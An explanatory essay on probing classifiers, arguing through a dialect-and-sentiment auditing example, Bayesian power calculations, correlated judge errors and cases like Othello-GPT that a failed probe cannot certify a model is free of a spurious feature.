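# Why a failed probe cannot certify that a model is free of a spurious feature

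## Spurious features, probes and what a null result might mean

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, its internal activations, before it produces an output. Probing is one of the most common ways to study those activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or an author's gender, from the activations of a network whose weights stay fixed. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces it to 2015 studies that looked for grammatical properties in word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model.

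Auditors have since also used probes to check whether a model carries information that it should not act on. If the probe can read the information, the auditor has found something, but whether a failed probe justifies reporting the model as clean depends on what the failure is supposed to show.

### A sentiment classifier and a misleading dialect

Suppose a company trains a classifier to label short social media posts as positive or negative. The training set holds 100,000 posts, half positive and half negative. Some posts are in African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and the rest are in Standard American English (SAE). By an accident of data collection, 80% of the negative posts are in AAE and 80% of the positive ones are in SAE. Dialect does not make a post positive or negative, but a rule based on dialect alone would label 80% of the training posts correctly,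 and training favours any pattern that predicts the label.

Here the attribute, the named property under audit, is dialect. It is also a spurious feature, meaning an attribute that correlates with the task label in the training data but should not decide the answer. The correlation can be counted, but whether dialect should decide the answer is a judgment. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, gives the usual statistical definition of a spurious correlation, in which two variables appear related, but only through coincidence or some outside variable. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) found that researchers use the term more loosely, calling a correlation spurious because of its effect on a model's behaviour, performance or fairness. The auditor therefore has to decide that dialect is illegitimate evidence of sentiment before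 using a probe. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) calls the legitimate evidence, here the meaning of the words, the core feature.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) studied a close real counterpart of this example in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained sentiment classifiers on tweets, took the sentiment labels from emojis (which they then deleted from the text) and used AAE and SAE as stand-ins for the tweeter's race. Their classifier reached 67.4% accuracy on sentiment when dialect and sentiment were balanced against each other, and 79.5% when the two were skewed together. Later work on removing bias used the task as a test bed. *BLIND* (2022) uses 100,000 of these tweets, and *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) varies the skew on similar data, because a larger skew should make a classifier more likely to use the dialect.

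*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports such errors in emotion classifiers, which wrongly predicted anger more than twice as often on tweets in this dialect as on tweets in General American English.

### How a probing audit runs

An auditor now wants to know whether the company's classifier has picked up dialect. She freezes its weights, runs a set of posts through it, and records the activations at one chosen point, such as the 300 numbers that the middle layer computes at the last word. That vector is the representation of the post, written *h*(*x*) for a post *x*. A different layer or word gives a different representation, so a result obtained at one point may not hold at another.

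Each post also needs a dialect label, *z*, and these labels are rarely clean. Elazar and Goldberg took theirs from the corpus described in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), where a statistical model had assigned tweets to groups based on the author's location and choice of words. They kept only tweets with a confidence above 80%. A dialect label is also only a rough guide to race because, as the corpus paper notes, not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American. Labelling errors also lower the probe's score. If one label in ten is wrong at random, a probe that identifies every dialect correctly scores 90%.

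The mix of posts also affects a probe's accuracy. If the auditor reused the company's skewed data, a probe could predict dialect with 80% accuracy just by detecting sentiment in the vector and labeling every negative post "AAE". Elazar and Goldberg avoided this by training and testing their probe on balanced data, with as many positive as negative posts in each dialect.

Once she has the vectors and labels, the auditor trains the probe *g* to predict *z* from *h*(*x*). She chooses a probe family, the set of functions that the probe can express. The usual choice is a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the 300 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A small neural network with a hidden layer has a higher capacity, meaning that its family is richer and includes more complicated ways of combining the numbers. The auditor scores the trained probe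 on posts that she kept out of the training, because a probe can memorise its training posts.

The auditor needs a baseline to interpret a probe's score. On balanced data, a constant guess gets 50%. With 1,000 held-out posts, a probe that guesses at random scores between about 47% and 53% in 95% of trials. If the auditor's probe scores 51%, which is within that range, she has a null result, meaning an audit in which the detector does not beat its stated baseline.

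Belinkov lists several baselines stricter than a constant guess. One is a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights, since even random activations preserve a good deal of the input. Another comparison gives selectivity, the probe's margin over its own score on randomly assigned labels. These comparisons mostly guard against reading too much into a high score. For a null result, the upper end of the scale matters more, but auditors report it less often. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes reading every probe score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. In one of its tests, on networks trained to combine the results of several studies, the share of variance that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered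 about the same fraction of the available range. The score dropped because the full input could predict less in the new data, not because the representation had got worse.

Elazar and Goldberg's figures can be read the same way. A classifier trained directly on the text to predict the race label reached 83.9%. The probe on the sentiment classifier reached 64.5% when the sentiment data were balanced, against a baseline of 50%, and 73.5% when they were skewed. If the direct classifier had reached only 52%, a failed probe would have been almost no evidence about the sentiment model, because the posts would hardly have revealed race.

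Probes are the main instrument of this kind but not the only one. The term attribute auditor covers any learned detector whose output people use to judge whether a model carries or uses an attribute. (An attribute auditor is thus a piece of software, and the auditor is the person who runs it.)

### Four claims that hide in one number

The auditor's 51% could end up in her report as any of these statements:

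1. This trained probe failed to predict dialect from the representation.
2. No probe in its family succeeds. Dialect is not decodable, which is to say that no linear classifier can predict it above baseline from this representation.
3. The representation holds no information about dialect. Even an observer with unlimited computing power would guess no better for having seen the vector; in the language of information theory, the mutual information is zero.
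4. The model does not rely on dialect. If an author had written the same post in the other dialect, with everything else unchanged, the classifier's output would have been the same.

She has observed only that one trained probe failed. The company wants to hear that its model does not rely on dialect. Ideally, it wants a certificate, meaning a statement that the attribute is absent or bounded, with a proven limit on how often such statements are wrong. The running example is enough to distinguish these claims.

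A probe can fail even when another probe in the same family would succeed, because training is a search through the family and the search can miss. If an auditor has labelled only 200 posts, a linear probe with 300 weights can fit them perfectly in countless ways, most of which will do badly on new posts. With 20,000 labelled posts, the same procedure might have led her to a different linear probe that scores 70%. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor in this position. In three audits of the same model, her linear probe for gender has an AUC of 1.0 on matched pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", 0.70 on a realistic corpus where about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with sparser markers. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the probe ranks a random member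 of one group above a random member of the other, so 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. She cannot distinguish the 0.55 from guessing.

Every probe in a family can fail to detect information that a richer family could detect. Suppose that two of the 300 numbers carry dialect jointly. In AAE posts they are both +1 or both −1, and in SAE posts one is +1 and the other −1. All four combinations are equally common, and the other 298 numbers are noise unrelated to dialect. Any linear probe's scores for the two dialects centre on the same value and spread evenly to either side, so an AAE post outranks an SAE post exactly half the time and the AUC is 0.5. But the product of the two numbers identifies the dialect of every post correctly. Even a linear probe could classify three of the four combinations correctly with a fixed cut-off, so its accuracy would reveal a signal that its AUC does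 not. A claim about a family of probes is therefore incomplete unless it names both the family and the score.

Whether a representation contains information about a feature does not determine whether the model relies on that feature. The representation may contain information about dialect that the rest of the network does not use, for instance because later layers give no weight to the numbers that carry it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention this possibility in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of methods for studying the internals of AI systems, and describe such information as left over from earlier processing. Chalmers (2025) points out more generally in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that probing depends on information (how activity correlates with the world) and not on use (what the activity does further along in the system).

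A probe can also fail to find dialect when the model does use it. The auditor recorded only the vector at the last word. Dialect may be missing from that vector and still affect the output through the vectors at other words. Probing the final vector, from which the classifier computes its answer, rules this out, but the probe can still miss dialect. Suppose, artificially, that the final vector reduces to a single number, which is +1 for AAE posts that mention sport and SAE posts that do not, and −1 for all other posts. If half the posts in each dialect mention sport, the number is +1 equally often in both, so no probe can recover the dialect from it. But rewriting any post in the other dialect flips the number, and may flip the sentiment label too.

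Elazar and Goldberg's definitions show how easily the four claims can be confused. They call an attribute "leaked" if they can train a classifier to predict it from the representation better than chance, and "guarded" if they cannot. They also reason that if the representation does not predict the attribute, then the model's decision does not depend on it. That inference is sound for group averages, because a representation that held no information about dialect would give both dialects the same share of positive labels. It does not cover what would happen to an individual post, as the sport example shows. The inference also requires a fact about the representation itself, whereas "guarded" only describes the outcome of someone's attempts to train a classifier.

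Unlike the other three, reliance can be examined without looking at the model's internals. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes an audit of six language models on AAE tweets and their SAE translations. The models' sentiment labels differed between the two versions for 15% to 53% of the pairs. Some of these differences may come from translations that changed the meaning, so the researchers also computed agreement on a subset that passed extra translation checks. For one model, Gemma-3, agreement rose only from 84.9% to 86.6%.

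### How researchers have read low accuracy

Belinkov's survey shows that researchers often treat a failed probe as evidence that a property is absent. He writes that they have taken good performance to show several things about a representation, such as its quality or how readily a property can be extracted from it, and low performance to show that the property is not present or not usable. He quotes two influential papers as examples. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema wrote in 2018 that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that if they could not train a classifier to predict a property from a sentence's vector, then the vector did not encode the property, which they immediately qualified as "not encoded in a useful way". That qualification changes the claim from whether the information is present to whether it is useful,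 but a single failed probe cannot establish either claim.

More recent writing is more careful but sometimes still claims too much. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model's training data contains test questions, cites Belinkov's survey for the view that a negative result is weak evidence of absence and shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. This claim is much more modest than that of Hupkes and colleagues, but it still generalizes from the failure of one trained probe to all linear probes.

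Barez and colleagues write that high probe accuracy indicates that the information is present, while low accuracy suggests that it is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. The case of Hai and Li's auditor adds a third explanation, since her probe was of the right kind but she had too few informative sentences. Barez and colleagues call it inappropriate to conclude from low probe accuracy that a property is not encoded, or to claim from probing alone that a model uses a property. They list auditing for encoded sensitive information as an appropriate use.

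## Why detection and exclusion need different evidence

The claim that a feature is present and the claim that it is absent differ in logical form, and an audit that can establish one usually cannot establish the other. The researchers whom Belinkov quotes nevertheless treated a failed probe as the reverse of a successful one.

### One decoder against every decoder

Take the linear probes from the running example. "Dialect is decodable" means that at least one linear classifier predicts dialect above baseline from the representation, so a single working classifier proves it. "Dialect is not decodable" means that every linear classifier fails. In symbols, let *F* be the probe family, *A*(*g*) the accuracy that a probe *g* would reach on an unlimited supply of new posts, and *b* the baseline:

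- decodable: there is some *g* in *F* with *A*(*g*) > *b*
- not decodable: every *g* in *F* has *A*(*g*) ≤ *b*

There are infinitely many linear classifiers on 300 numbers, since each weight can take any value. An audit trains one of them, or perhaps a few dozen. Even if all of these probes fail, the auditor has not checked the others.

Training searches a family of probes for a good one, so a trained probe's failure is stronger evidence than a randomly chosen probe's, but it doesn't prove that no probe could find the feature. *DirectProbe* (2021) points out that the outcome depends on the optimizer, the starting weights and the type of classifier, and calls it "untenable" to enumerate every possible classifier for a task.

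An auditor can sometimes settle a question about a whole family of classifiers without training any of them. *DirectProbe* examines the geometry of the vectors and can determine whether any linear classifier perfectly separates the two groups in a dataset. This is narrower than what the auditor needs to know, because a linear probe can beat the baseline on new posts even when no linear classifier separates the dataset perfectly.

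A probe also discards most of its input. The auditor's linear probe reduces 300 numbers to one score, and the score to one of two labels. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, works out what this implies for a pair of inputs. If the probe gives two posts different outputs, their representations must differ, because a fixed function always gives the same output for the same vector. Posts that get the same output may have the same representation or different ones.

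In the earlier example where two numbers jointly carry dialect, a probe that puts all its weight on the first number gives the same score to an AAE post with (+1, +1) and an SAE post with (+1, −1), although the second number distinguishes them. Mahran concludes that a probe can certify the absence of a distinction only if it preserves all the information in the representation, and a probe with two possible outputs discards nearly all of it.

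### What a successful probe proves

A probe can succeed by detecting another property that tends to accompany the attribute, so success is not conclusive, as we have assumed it to be so far.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested a probe on a representation that lacks the feature for a concept but keeps the feature for the model's main task. When the concept and the task were uncorrelated, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, as it should be when the concept's feature is missing. Accuracy rose as the researchers increased the correlation, even though the concept's feature was still missing.

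It can be hard to tell from the original data whether a probe has learned its target or a feature that correlates with it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), a philosophical defence of probing and related methods, discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes on LLaMA's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The probes reached accuracies between 72.2% and 97.3%, but when they were tested on negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth only in the original statements.

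*Excess Separability* describes a similar problem with probes for detecting which texts a model saw in training. One such probe had an AUC of 0.698 on a benchmark where the seen texts were older than the unseen ones, so topic and style could reveal which texts were which. Its AUC was only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, where the seen and unseen items came from the same dataset. The models also differed, so the dates may not explain the whole gap.

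Even in these cases, one working probe proves decodability as the term is defined. A probe that predicts dialect through sentiment still predicts dialect above baseline on posts where the two are correlated. Yetman similarly argues that a probe that succeeds through a correlate still shows that the representation carries information about the attribute, if only indirectly. Success on these posts does not prove that the representation carries dialect separately from sentiment, or that the probe would work on a different mix of posts.

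Probes can also produce false successes by luck. Suppose the auditor trains 20 probes on a representation that contains no information about dialect, and each has an independent 5% chance of beating the baseline by accident. The chance that at least one beats it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

A positive result is also open to doubt, but the auditor can test it. She can run the probe on fresh posts to rule out luck or on balanced posts to rule out sentiment, as Levinstein and Herrmann did with negation. After a null result, she has only probes that don't work. Running them again would confirm that they don't work, but she would learn nothing about the probes she never trained.

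### Absence of evidence as evidence of absence

The best reply to this argument is that it sets the bar at proof, which auditors rarely have for anything. A failed probe might fall short of proof and still be good evidence. An essay on the website Read the Sequences shows that it must be evidence of some kind. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the representation carries dialect and *E* the event that the probe detects it. The probability of *H* before the audit is a weighted average of its probabilities after the two possible outcomes:

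P(*H*) = P(*E*) · P(*H* | *E*) + P(not *E*) · P(*H* | not *E*)

If a detection would raise the probability above its starting value, a null result has to lower it, because the average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the starting value. So the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false as it stands. The same essay adds that this evidence may be strong or very weak, depending on how likely the cause was to leave a visible sign.

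In an audit, this likelihood is the power, meaning the probability that the audit detects an attribute present at a stated strength. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 500 carry dialect at that strength and 500 do not carry it at all, so the prior probability is 50%. The audit raises a false alarm on 5% of the clean models, which leaves 475 of them with a null result. If its power is 45%, it misses 275 of the 500 models that carry dialect. There are then 750 null results, and 275 of them, or 37%, come from models that carry the attribute. If its power is 95%, it misses only 25, and the share falls to 25 in 500, or 5%. For a prior of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, Bayes' rule gives:

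P(present | null result) = (1 − power) / (1 − power + 0.95)

| Power | Probability of presence after a null result | Probability of presence after a detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 37% | 90% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

An audit with a power of 5% flags clean models as often as the others, so neither outcome is evidence. In the middle row, a mediocre audit raises the probability from 50% to 90% if it detects dialect, but lowers it only to 37% if it finds nothing. The logical difference between "some" and "every" has become a difference in how far each result moves the probability.

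Detection and exclusion need different evidence because the auditor can set the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate, which depends on the unknown strength of the signal. With 1,000 held-out posts, she can set the false-alarm rate to 5% by counting only accuracies above about 52.6% as detections. A probe whose true accuracy is 52.4% would clear that cut-off about 45% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 55.2% would clear it about 95% of the time. A null result is therefore good evidence against the stronger signal but little evidence against the weaker one. These figures overstate the audit's chance of detecting a signal because they assume that training has already found the probe.

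The auditor's conclusion also depends on her prior. Dialect alone predicts 80% of the labels in the company's training data, so she might reasonably start with a 90% probability that the classifier learned dialect, instead of 50%. After a null result, that probability would fall to 84% if the test's power is 45%, and to 32% if its power is 95%.

The same difficulty arises in other sciences. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) re-examines experiments that originally found no effect, drawn from a large replication project in cancer biology. It uses the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, a factor well above 1 supports absence, one well below 1 supports presence, and one near 1 supports neither. In most cases the factor gave no substantial evidence either way, even where a non-significant result might have been counted as a successful replication.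 The auditor's null result gives a factor of 1.7 (0.95/0.55) in favour of absence if her test has 45% power, and 19 (0.95/0.05) if it has 95% power. Such evidence is commonly called substantial only when the factor is at least 3.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to tying the question so closely to the chance of a detection. Scientists who study the distant past often argue from missing evidence, although their hopes of finding any were seldom high. He proposes that such arguments are warranted because they provide a scaffold for investigating auxiliary hypotheses. An auditor could likewise treat a null result as a reason to check whether the labels were accurate or whether the audit recorded the right layer. That would justify more work on the model, but not telling the company that the model is clean.

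The calculation also helps with an apparent disagreement about probes. *Excess Separability* treats a negative result as weak evidence of absence. Yetman agrees about a single probe, calling its failure "poor evidence". He compares the probe to a child who can't follow scavenger-hunt clues that an adult could solve. But he recommends trying many different probes, and writes that if all of them fail, this is "strong (though defeasible) evidence" that the information is missing.

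Both can be right because they assume different amounts of power. Suppose one probe has 45% power and its failure leaves the probability of a real signal at 37%. If five such probes make errors independently, all five miss a real signal only 5% of the time, and five failures lower the probability to 6%. If the five always miss the same signals and raise the same false alarms, the last four failures add no evidence and the probability stays at 37%. Whether repeated failures are "strong" evidence, as Yetman puts it, depends on how much the probes differ in what they miss, which can't be determined from the number of failures.

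### When several auditors find nothing

Using several attribute auditors reduces the share of missed models only if the auditors don't all miss the same ones. Suppose three auditors each miss 30% of the models that carry dialect, and the company clears a model only if all three find nothing. If their misses are independent, they jointly miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of those models. If they all miss the same models, they jointly miss 30%, as many as one auditor would miss alone.

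Real groups probably fall in between, and even a small shared blind spot can account for most of the models that every auditor misses. Suppose 10% of the models carry dialect only at a layer that none of the three auditors examines, and the auditors' remaining misses are independent. Each auditor still misses 30% overall, but all three now miss 11%. Adding more auditors who examine the same layer as these three would never bring that figure below 10%.

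The best measurements of shared errors come from language models acting as judges, which grade text or choose between answers, rather than from probes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one collection of 71 models, 97.5% of pairs chose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time, the rate expected if both models guessed at random among the three wrong options. In a collection of 349 models, every pair agreed more often than its random baseline.

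In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 items. For each item, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. On the 319 items where the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

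Kohli converts such correlations into an effective number of judges, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise it above 1/*r*, about 2.6.

Choosing more accurate judges, or judges from different companies, doesn't necessarily help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91% to 93% of the items in one benchmark. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In contrast, adding five weaker judges, all small open-weight models, to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83.

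An average correlation can still hide how often all the models fail at once, which is what the company most needs to know. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a pool of 15 frontier models that were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model based on their average correlation of 0.46 predicted far fewer such failures, and would have needed a correlation of 0.88 to reproduce them. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors were concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority's decisions became less reliable.

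None of this gives a figure for probes, whose misses may overlap more or less than these errors do. But there is little reason to assume the misses are independent, because several probes in one audit typically use the same recorded vectors, dialect labels and posts. If the auditor recorded vectors for the wrong word or the labels are poor, every probe is affected.

### Checking the checker

All these calculations assumed a known miss rate, such as 30%, which somebody has to measure. One way is to compare the auditor with another auditor. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows how little this can establish when nobody knows the right answers. If two experts disagree on a test, they cannot both have answered everything correctly. If they agree completely, they may both be right on every question or both be wrong on every question.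 *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes the same limit for language models that grade other models, and adds that only known answers can show that agreeing judges are correct. So if two auditors both find no dialect, the company cannot use their agreement to check either of them.

A better auditor could check the first, but then someone has to measure the better auditor's miss rate. Corrada-Emmanuel calls the result "infinite monitoring chains". Mahran reaches a similar conclusion from how an evaluator treats different inputs as the same. An evaluator's reports about itself depend on the distinctions it can already draw, so its own readings cannot show which inputs it confuses. Finding these would take an evaluator that draws finer distinctions, but that evaluator has limits too, so the regress has "no privileged end point".

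In practice, auditors end the chain with cases whose answers they already know, such as models in which they have planted a dialect signal of known strength. This is much better than asking another auditor, but someone still has to confirm that the answers are right. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people compare chatbots' replies, human judgments agree only about 80% of the time. Small random mistakes in the answers may do little harm. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately flipped between 1% and 10% of their reference labels, the average correlation they measured between judges' errors stayed between 0.208 and 0.226. Systematic mistakes are more serious, because an auditor that makes the same mistakes will look more accurate than it is.

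Known cases also have to resemble the unknown ones. An auditor who detects 95% of planted signals must assume that she would detect signals a model learned by itself in training equally well, and testing more planted signals of the same kind cannot check this assumption. If dialect takes a form that is harder to detect in the company's classifier, and her real detection rate is 45%, then after a null result she will report a 5% chance that the signal is present when she should report 37%.

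## Probe capacity and null results that a second probe overturned

The form of a signal matters because each probe family can express only some rules. On the 300-number vectors of the running example, a linear probe has 301 adjustable values (a weight for each number, plus a threshold). A higher-capacity probe with one hidden layer of 300 units has 90,601 and can respond to combinations of the numbers. In several well-known cases, a first probe found little or nothing, and a second probe on the same network found the attribute.

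### Two bits that a linear probe cannot combine

The two numbers that together encoded dialect in the running example are a case of parity. In the simplest version, a representation stores two independent bits, *a* and *b*, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The attribute *z* is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, so the two bits together determine *z*. A linear probe gives each combination a score, *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*, and predicts "differ" when the score is above zero.

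| *a* | *b* | *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *c* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ + *c* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ + *c* |

The two scores for matching bits add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*, and so do the two scores for differing bits. Both groups therefore have the same average score whatever the weights, and weights that push some scores the right way push others equally far the wrong way. Auditors usually train a probe by minimising a loss such as cross-entropy, where a push the wrong way raises the loss more than an equal push the right way lowers it. The loss is therefore lowest when both weights are zero and the probe gives every input a 50% chance, and more training data would not change this.

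A fixed cut-off can get three of the four combinations right by predicting "differ" when *a* + *b* is above ½. Training does not settle on that rule because the one combination it gets wrong, (1, 1), lies three times as far from the cut-off as the others, and cross-entropy heavily penalises errors far from the cut-off.

Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. The first computes max(0, *a* − *b*) and the second computes max(0, *b* − *a*). Their sum is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, so a cut-off at ½ always separates the two cases.

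*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) compared linear models to a network with one hidden layer on images of handwritten digits. When the task was to tell whether a single digit was odd or even, the linear models did nearly as well as the network. When it was to tell whether the sum of three digits was odd or even, the network reached almost 80% accuracy and the linear models barely beat chance.

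Networks trained on real data may often be easier to probe than the two-bit example. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of small artificial networks, cites an observation by Marks that models commonly contain a direction for whether two input features differ. If so, a linear probe can read the parity. The two-bit example proves that a linear probe can miss a perfect signal, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

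### Five causes of a miss

A weak probe family is only one reason a probe can miss an attribute that the network carries. The table lists five reasons, each with a case from the dialect audit and a second probe that would find the attribute.

| Cause | In the dialect audit | A second probe that would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The family is too weak | Two numbers carry dialect jointly, and the probe is linear | A probe with a small hidden layer |
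| Training misses the best member of the family | The search stops at a poor set of weights | The same kind of probe, trained again from other starting weights |
| The labels use the wrong terms | The network tracks whether a reply is in the same dialect as the post it answers | A linear probe for "same dialect" |
| The layer or position is wrong | Dialect is in the vectors at earlier words, not the last one | A probe on those vectors |
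| The data are unsuitable | The posts contain few dialect markers | The same probe on posts that contain more |

A null result does not reveal which of these causes is at work, or whether the attribute is simply absent.

Training may not find the best probe, even among linear ones. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained linear probes for 148 visual concepts, such as "dog" and "car", on the activations of an image classifier. With only 100 training images per probe, different training algorithms produced significantly different probes. Probes with hidden layers are harder to train because their loss can have several local minima, and training may stop at a poor one.

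Hai and Li's auditor had too few informative sentences, but data can also be unsuitable in less obvious ways. Suppose the attribute is now the bit *a* itself, which a linear probe can read easily, but the auditor trains her probe only on posts where *b* is 0. On those posts, "*a* is 1" and "the bits differ" are the same thing. If the network also has a direction for the difference, the probe may learn that instead. It will then be right on every new post where *b* is 0 and wrong on every post where *b* is 1, so it will score 50% if the two are equally common. *Compressed Computation* describes this failure and explains why it may be rarer than it sounds. In its toy network, the direction for the difference needed much larger weights than the direction for the single bit, and auditors usually train probes with a penalty on large weights.

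### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known case of a probe that used the wrong terms comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, which suggested that it tracked the discs.

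Researchers trained probes to predict from a model's 512 activations whether each square of an Othello board was empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates of 20.4% to 23.1% across the eight layers, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% on a network with random weights. Discs covered about 47% of the squares, so a probe that knew which squares were occupied but guessed the colour at random would have been wrong on about 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes had therefore probably learned little about colour. The researchers concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form. Probes with one hidden layer supported this conclusion, with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe never got below 25.4% on the random network, so its extra capacity alone did not explain the success.

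Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network using the labels "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of "black" and "white". The table gives each paper's lowest error rate across all layers.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
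| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

A linear probe trained on the new labels did better than the nonlinear probe had done on the old ones, again because of parity. Black discs are "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones, so a disc's colour depends jointly on whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A direction that represents "mine" corresponds to black on half the moves and white on the other half, and a linear colour probe averages the two. If the first researchers had probed only the odd-numbered moves, their linear colour probe should have worked.

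In hindsight, it is natural for the model to encode discs as the player's own or the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which also found accuracies above 99% with the new labels, points out that a player needs only this distinction to work out the legal moves. But people could label the data without noticing this, because they describe the board in terms of "black" and "white". Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". An auditor who labels posts "AAE" and "SAE" is likewise using categories that suit her, and a network could use dialect in some other form.

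The linear colour probes had also missed something the model used. When Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction to the activations, the model's predicted moves shifted to those legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of wrong predictions from 2.72 to 0.10.

In the same network, accuracy depended heavily on where the probe was applied. A linear probe for whether a square was empty was 76.8% accurate at the start of the first layer and 98.9% accurate just after that layer's attention heads, which copy information from earlier moves into the current vector. Before that step, the vector held little information beyond the latest move.

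### Numbers and weekdays

Othello-GPT is a toy model by current standards, but researchers have recently found similar cases in large language models. Earlier studies had used linear and multilayer probes to estimate the value of a number from a language model's activations. The estimates were rough, suggesting that the models stored numbers imprecisely, which might explain their arithmetic mistakes. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) argued that the probes were at fault. They studied models with a separate input vector for every whole number from 0 to 999. The values in these vectors tend to rise and fall in waves as the number increases, so the researchers built a probe that scores each candidate number against a fixed set of sine and cosine waves.

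For most of the models, the probe was nearly perfect on numbers left out of its training. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and when the vectors were shuffled among the numbers. The probe's scores are linear in the vector, so it is not more powerful in the ordinary sense than the earlier multilayer probes, which could express nonlinear rules and still did badly. Raising a probe's capacity helps only if the added rules include one that matches how the network stores the attribute.

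Their own probe also failed on one model, OLMo 2 32B, where its accuracy was low and the number vectors showed little of the wave pattern. The model still got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so it evidently tells numbers apart in a way the probe does not fit. The researchers accept that their method works only where the structure is known beforehand. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), a follow-up on six models, found that wave-based probes were more than 90% accurate in most of its tests, and treats those figures as a lower bound on how accurately the models represent numbers.

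Researchers disagree about how language models represent weekdays. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that models arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as finding which day falls a given number of days after another. A linear probe can pick out any single day on a circle, because one straight cut separates it from the rest. But no straight cut in the plane of the circle separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, so an auditor could miss a pattern like this in a clinic's schedule. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the circle. Real sentences produce vectors that fall between two days, and the paper examines whether these have moved around a ring or whether the surrounding text has merely shifted them. It takes passages that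 end in a weekday and swaps in each of the seven days while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. If researchers still disagree about the shape of a feature this familiar, an auditor can hardly be sure which probe would fit an unfamiliar one.

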